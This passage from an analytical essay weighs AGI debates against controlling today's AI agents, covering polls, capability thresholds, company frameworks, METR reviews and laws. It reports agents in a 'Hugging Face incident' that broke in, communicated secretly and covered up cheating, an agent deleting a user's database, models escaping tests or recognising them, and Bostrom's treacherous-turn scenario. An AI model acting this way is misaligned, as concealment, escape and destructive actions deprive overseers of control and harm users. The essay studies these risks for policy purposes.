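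The AGI claims may still have contributed to the alarm. Brockman made his at the launch of Astra, a model impressive enough to worry people by itself, so nobody can separate the effect of the word "AGI" from the effect of the model. The evidence shows only that talk of AGI preceded the alarm.

The alarm doesn't appear to have stopped the news from covering control. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that models had broken out of test environments and were becoming harder to monitor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked the warnings to the agents that attacked Hugging Face without their developers noticing. These are only two articles, and a proper answer would require counting the stories newspapers dropped to cover Coxon.

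Polls suggest that people kept their everyday worries about AI as well. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026). In late September the figure was 53 per cent, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls little changed, even though 73 per cent were now concerned about a threat to human survival. The Straits Times reports that the share who thought AI was affecting society negatively rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

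In October, after a month of headlines about extinction, 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, and 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. This is consistent with the Zurich experiments, but the poll had no comparison group, so it can't show what people would have thought if there had been fewer such headlines in September.

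Forlini complained that Coxon's warning left readers anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon had suggested agreements between companies to slow down, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models, but neither would help a bank supervise the agents it already runs. Still, a Quinnipiac University poll found 86 per cent support for making AI developers meet independent safety standards, and Senator Chris Van Hollen was calling for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Those demands would apply to existing systems too.

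Premise 4 therefore has little support as a claim about public concern. It remains unproven for press coverage, money and lawmaking, mostly because researchers have measured the effects of talk about extinction, not talk about AGI.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would begin with the people who control agendas and budgets. Researchers have already done parts of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four readings, including a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed officials in 2022 and again in 2023, which shows that researchers can survey people in government more than once.

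The new study could recruit legislators and their staff, and give each of them one of three articles at random. One would report the launch of a powerful model. Another would report the same facts but add a debate about whether the model is AGI. The third would replace that debate with a warning about extinction. Everyone would then divide 100 hours of committee time between controlling existing agents, preparing for AGI, other harms from AI, and subjects unrelated to AI. Because the total is fixed, nobody could rate everything as urgent. The displacement caused by the AGI debate would be

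D = H(launch) − H(AGI)

where H is the average number of hours that each group gives to controlling existing agents. If D is clearly above zero, the debate has taken time from control. If the AGI group takes its extra hours from roads and pensions, D will be close to zero and the premise fails, however long people spend on AGI. Supposing that answers typically vary by about 20 hours, the researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of five hours. That is 750 people, more than there are members of Congress, so they would have to include staff or state legislators. A parallel version could ask foundation officers to divide a grant budget.

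The researchers would also need to check what institutions actually do, because a legislator who allots 40 hours to AGI on a questionnaire may spend them on the budget instead. They could count committee hours, bills, grants and news articles about the control of agents in the months before and after each prominent claim that AGI has arrived. Huang alone has made such claims on three dates. Doing the same count around launches of similar models that nobody called AGI would help to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the technology. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as control, since a bill to ban superintelligence could be classed as being about either AGI or control.

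## Why a capability threshold might still matter for control

Suppose researchers ran that study and found that debating AGI takes committee hours away from controlling today's agents. The debate might still be worth those hours if some later system will make today's methods of control useless. According to Premise 5, no later threshold changes the control problem that much, but people who fear superintelligence have several arguments against this premise.

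### When people can't learn from a failure

Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer largely by studying the ones that failed. Replit improved its product the same way after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. This method works only while somebody can notice a failure, survive it and correct the system.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a system whose aims differ from its makers' might cooperate only until it is capable enough that they can't stop it. While it is weak, it gains nothing by resisting, because they would notice and switch it off. Bostrom called the change from cooperation to resistance the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, and years of safe operation could come just before a disaster.

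In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related argument that researchers have to develop their methods on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach after launch.

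Suppose each new generation of AI has a chance q of causing an irreversible failure. The chance of getting through n generations without one is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 50 generations is about 61 per cent. People can't reduce q by learning from an irreversible failure, so they have to learn enough from smaller ones.

People do learn from smaller failures. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). People disagree about whether such lessons will apply to a much more capable system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two reasons for doubt among the limits of its own assessment: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

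Bareis and colleagues (2026) point out that loss-of-control scenarios leave assumptions unstated. Bostrom's scenario has several, none of which follows from intelligence alone. The system must pursue the same aim across many tasks and hide it from people who can inspect its workings. It must also turn ability into money, machines or influence faster than people can respond, even if other AI systems help them.

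There is already some evidence of concealment. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of most talk of AI catastrophe, accepts that the agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated secretly and covered up their cheating. It sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition, but that does not help an overseer who missed the cover-up.

The argument from trial and error weakens the main support for premise 5, because success in correcting today's agents is weak evidence that people could correct a system capable of preventing its own correction. The argument doesn't prove that an uncontrollable system is coming.

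### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because of what the models couldn't do, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

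The reason for the low risk matters as much as the rating. If Anthropic's models are safe because their abilities are limited, each more capable model has less of that protection, even without new access. The company would then have to strengthen its safeguards before its models could defeat them. Anyone controlling today's models therefore has a practical reason to ask what the next ones will be able to do.

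Anthropic's argument about misalignment also relies on limited ability, since its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document.

METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' explanation of why the risk was low is therefore an informed judgement, and it applies to July's models, which Anthropic has since improved on.

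### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that does AI research is a modern counterpart to I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far this had gone, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded in November that AI was advancing there about twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

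Faster AI progress would affect control mainly by shortening the time left to prepare. At double the old pace, two years' worth of progress would take one year, and at five times the old pace it would take less than five months. Courts, inspectors and legislatures don't speed up to match. The European Union postponed Article 14 by 16 months for some systems, and at double the old pace, AI would make 32 months' worth of progress during that delay.

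OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI says it worries that new risks, including risks to human control of the system itself, could then appear faster than its oversight could find them. The second test corresponds roughly to m = 5, well above the top of METR's range for Anthropic, although the two measures use different starting points.

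*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI will probably reach one such threshold, the "superhuman AI researcher", in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Such a system wouldn't have to be AGI, but it would probably meet OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, in which case OpenAI's 2025 rules would require the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

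Their forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, which they take to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Such a large surprise is a reason to revise a forecast and to check the evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam's figures on how agents perform at work also suggest caution. Mowshowitz expects rapid progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

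If AGI arrived two or three years later than forecast, the delay wouldn't help lawmakers much, since a major law can take that long to draft and bring into force. More capable AI might speed up research on control, but people would then be relying on the models they were trying to check, and some of the work, such as training inspectors, would still take human time. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left the team in August 2026, warns that self-improving systems could take progress "from merely fast to uncontrollable". Even if control methods remained sound in principle, people might not have time to adapt them to each new system.

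### A line that everyone can name

A threshold can also help people act together. Suppose three companies would each stop at a dangerous point if the other two did. One thinks the danger begins when AI writes most of its code, another when a model can break into a bank's computers, and the third when a model matches its best researcher. Whichever stops first loses business to the others and can't accuse them of breaking a promise. A shared threshold would help all three even if it was somewhat arbitrary, just as a rule about which side of the road to drive on helps drivers.

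In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes capping the computing used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations, and the computing used to run it at 10²⁰ operations a second. Inspectors can check compliance by counting chips, although neither cap measures intelligence or controllability. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps, however, because engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

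In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. A proposal about permission settings would probably not have attracted such a varied group.

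The statement's signatories made controllability a condition for lifting the ban, so for them, debating the threshold is a way of demanding control. If they dropped the debate, they would lose a cause that people with very different politics can support. A ban would still need a more exact definition of superintelligence than the statement provides, especially now that American agencies use "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI.

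### Whether people can simply withhold power

One reply to these arguments uses Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. If people can withhold power from a system however capable it is, they never have to reach a point where they can no longer correct mistakes.

This works better for a power station, which a model can't run until somebody connects it, than for AI research. To automate research, a company has to let a model write the company's code, run experiments on its computers and help train later models. Companies have a strong commercial reason to grant this access, and OpenAI's staff have already said how much they would give up to keep their agents. Restricting a model only at release isn't enough either. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described urgent work to strengthen monitoring, alignment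 and containment at every stage of training.

Others think control could disappear without any decisive moment. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose influence even when every system does what its owner wants. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to voters than one that depends on their income tax.

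The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society until it collapses in a crisis it could once have survived. In that case, waiting for a capability threshold before acting would mean acting too late.

This is a serious objection to treating AGI as an alarm, but it gives premise 5 only limited support. Gradual loss of control also depends on growing capability, because a tax office won't replace its inspectors with a system that can't do their work. OpenAI's definition of AGI comes close to describing the change that Kulveit and his co-authors fear. A government could watch for that change by tracking the share of national income that goes to wages. Gradual and sudden loss of control could also make each other worse,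 since people who had handed over most of their institutions to AI would find it harder to respond to a system that escaped.

### How a capability threshold works

As a compromise, companies have tried replacing AGI as the threshold with specific, testable abilities that call for extra safeguards. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is an example.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI watches for abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies if it offers a plausible and measurable route to severe harm that earlier tools didn't allow. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, a condition that puts the argument about trial and error into practice.

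Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

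OpenAI compared these results with its two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August the company said only that it "cannot rule out" this level, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Acting on the possibility was sensible because a test can miss an ability the model has.

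The capability level determined which safeguards OpenAI had to apply. A High rating requires protection against misuse before release, and a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that can stop suspicious actions. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work that had nothing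 to do with security.

Unlike the announcement of an AGI era, the rating gave OpenAI's staff specific things to do, but it didn't ensure that those things were enough. Astra failed to refuse about one trick request in twelve, leaving other safeguards to catch them. One of those safeguards reads the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. Yet according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI also reported a substantial decline in how well that reasoning can be monitored, so the safeguard worked less well on the model that most needed it.

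Companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August as Astra approached the top level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research during the period covered by its latest risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests of models' ability to automate AI research had also stopped being informative, because the models had reached the top of the scale.

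Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, and he wants the company to specify what result would have triggered its next biological threshold. He has a point, because a capability threshold can be as vague as AGI if nobody knows what counts as crossing it. A well-chosen threshold describes a particular danger that outside experts can test for, for example by giving a model a protected browser and seeing whether it breaks in.

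### Loss of control in law

Voluntary rules bind a company only as long as it chooses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's current rules as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Lawmakers in Europe and California have tried to make such promises harder to abandon without relying on the term AGI.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four named risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control covers situations in which people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies define their own levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and must consider a model's tendencies, access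 to tools and human oversight.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, including their capability thresholds, and follow them. Under the law, a model evading its developer's or user's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

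| | OpenAI's framework | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | OpenAI's most capable models | Signatories' models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | OpenAI | Each company, with oversight by the EU's AI Office | Each company, which must publish them |
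| Where loss of control comes in | Mainly under self-improvement, with related abilities under study | A risk that every signatory must assess | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and a type of incident to report |
| What a company must do | Add safeguards or halt development | Keep risk acceptable, or hold the model back | Follow its published framework |

Developers in California must also report a loss of control to the state, but only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, wouldn't qualify under that rule. It might qualify under another provision, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but that provision excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Officials who wanted to learn from small failures before a large one would need a lower threshold for reporting.

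### Four triggers on one agent

Suppose a water company uses an agent to keep its office computers up to date. At first the agent suggests updates and a technician installs them. In March the company lets it install them overnight without approval. In June it gives the agent a login to the computers that control the pumps. In September the supplier switches to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws. In December another update gives the agent lasting memory, which lets it get a full score on a test of AGI.

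| Trigger | Goes off in | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | March | Mistakes that take effect before anyone checks them | How much damage a mistake could do |
| Access granted | June | The chance that a mistake stops the water supply | Access the agent could gain without permission |
| Specific capability | September | The chance that the agent breaks into other systems | Ordinary mistakes, and dangers nobody has tested for |
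| AGI | December | A broad change in ability, including abilities nobody thought to test | Every earlier change |

The company made the March and June changes itself, so it could review the risks first. But it might not even notice the September change. Only the supplier or the model's developer is well placed to run the tests, so one of them would have to warn the company.

The capability trigger matters even if the company never provides the pump login, because from September the agent might be able to reach the pumps from the office network without it. But a much weaker model with the login could stop the pumps by installing a faulty update, and a test of hacking ability would not detect that risk.

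The AGI trigger comes last in this example, but it could come first if nobody had yet tested the model's particular abilities. The company would then have a reason to run those tests, though it couldn't work out from the trigger alone which precautions to take.

The other triggers would. In March the company needs a quick way to reverse an update, and in June it needs a technician on call who can run the pumps by hand. By September it may have to disconnect the pumps from the office network and send somebody to update them in person.
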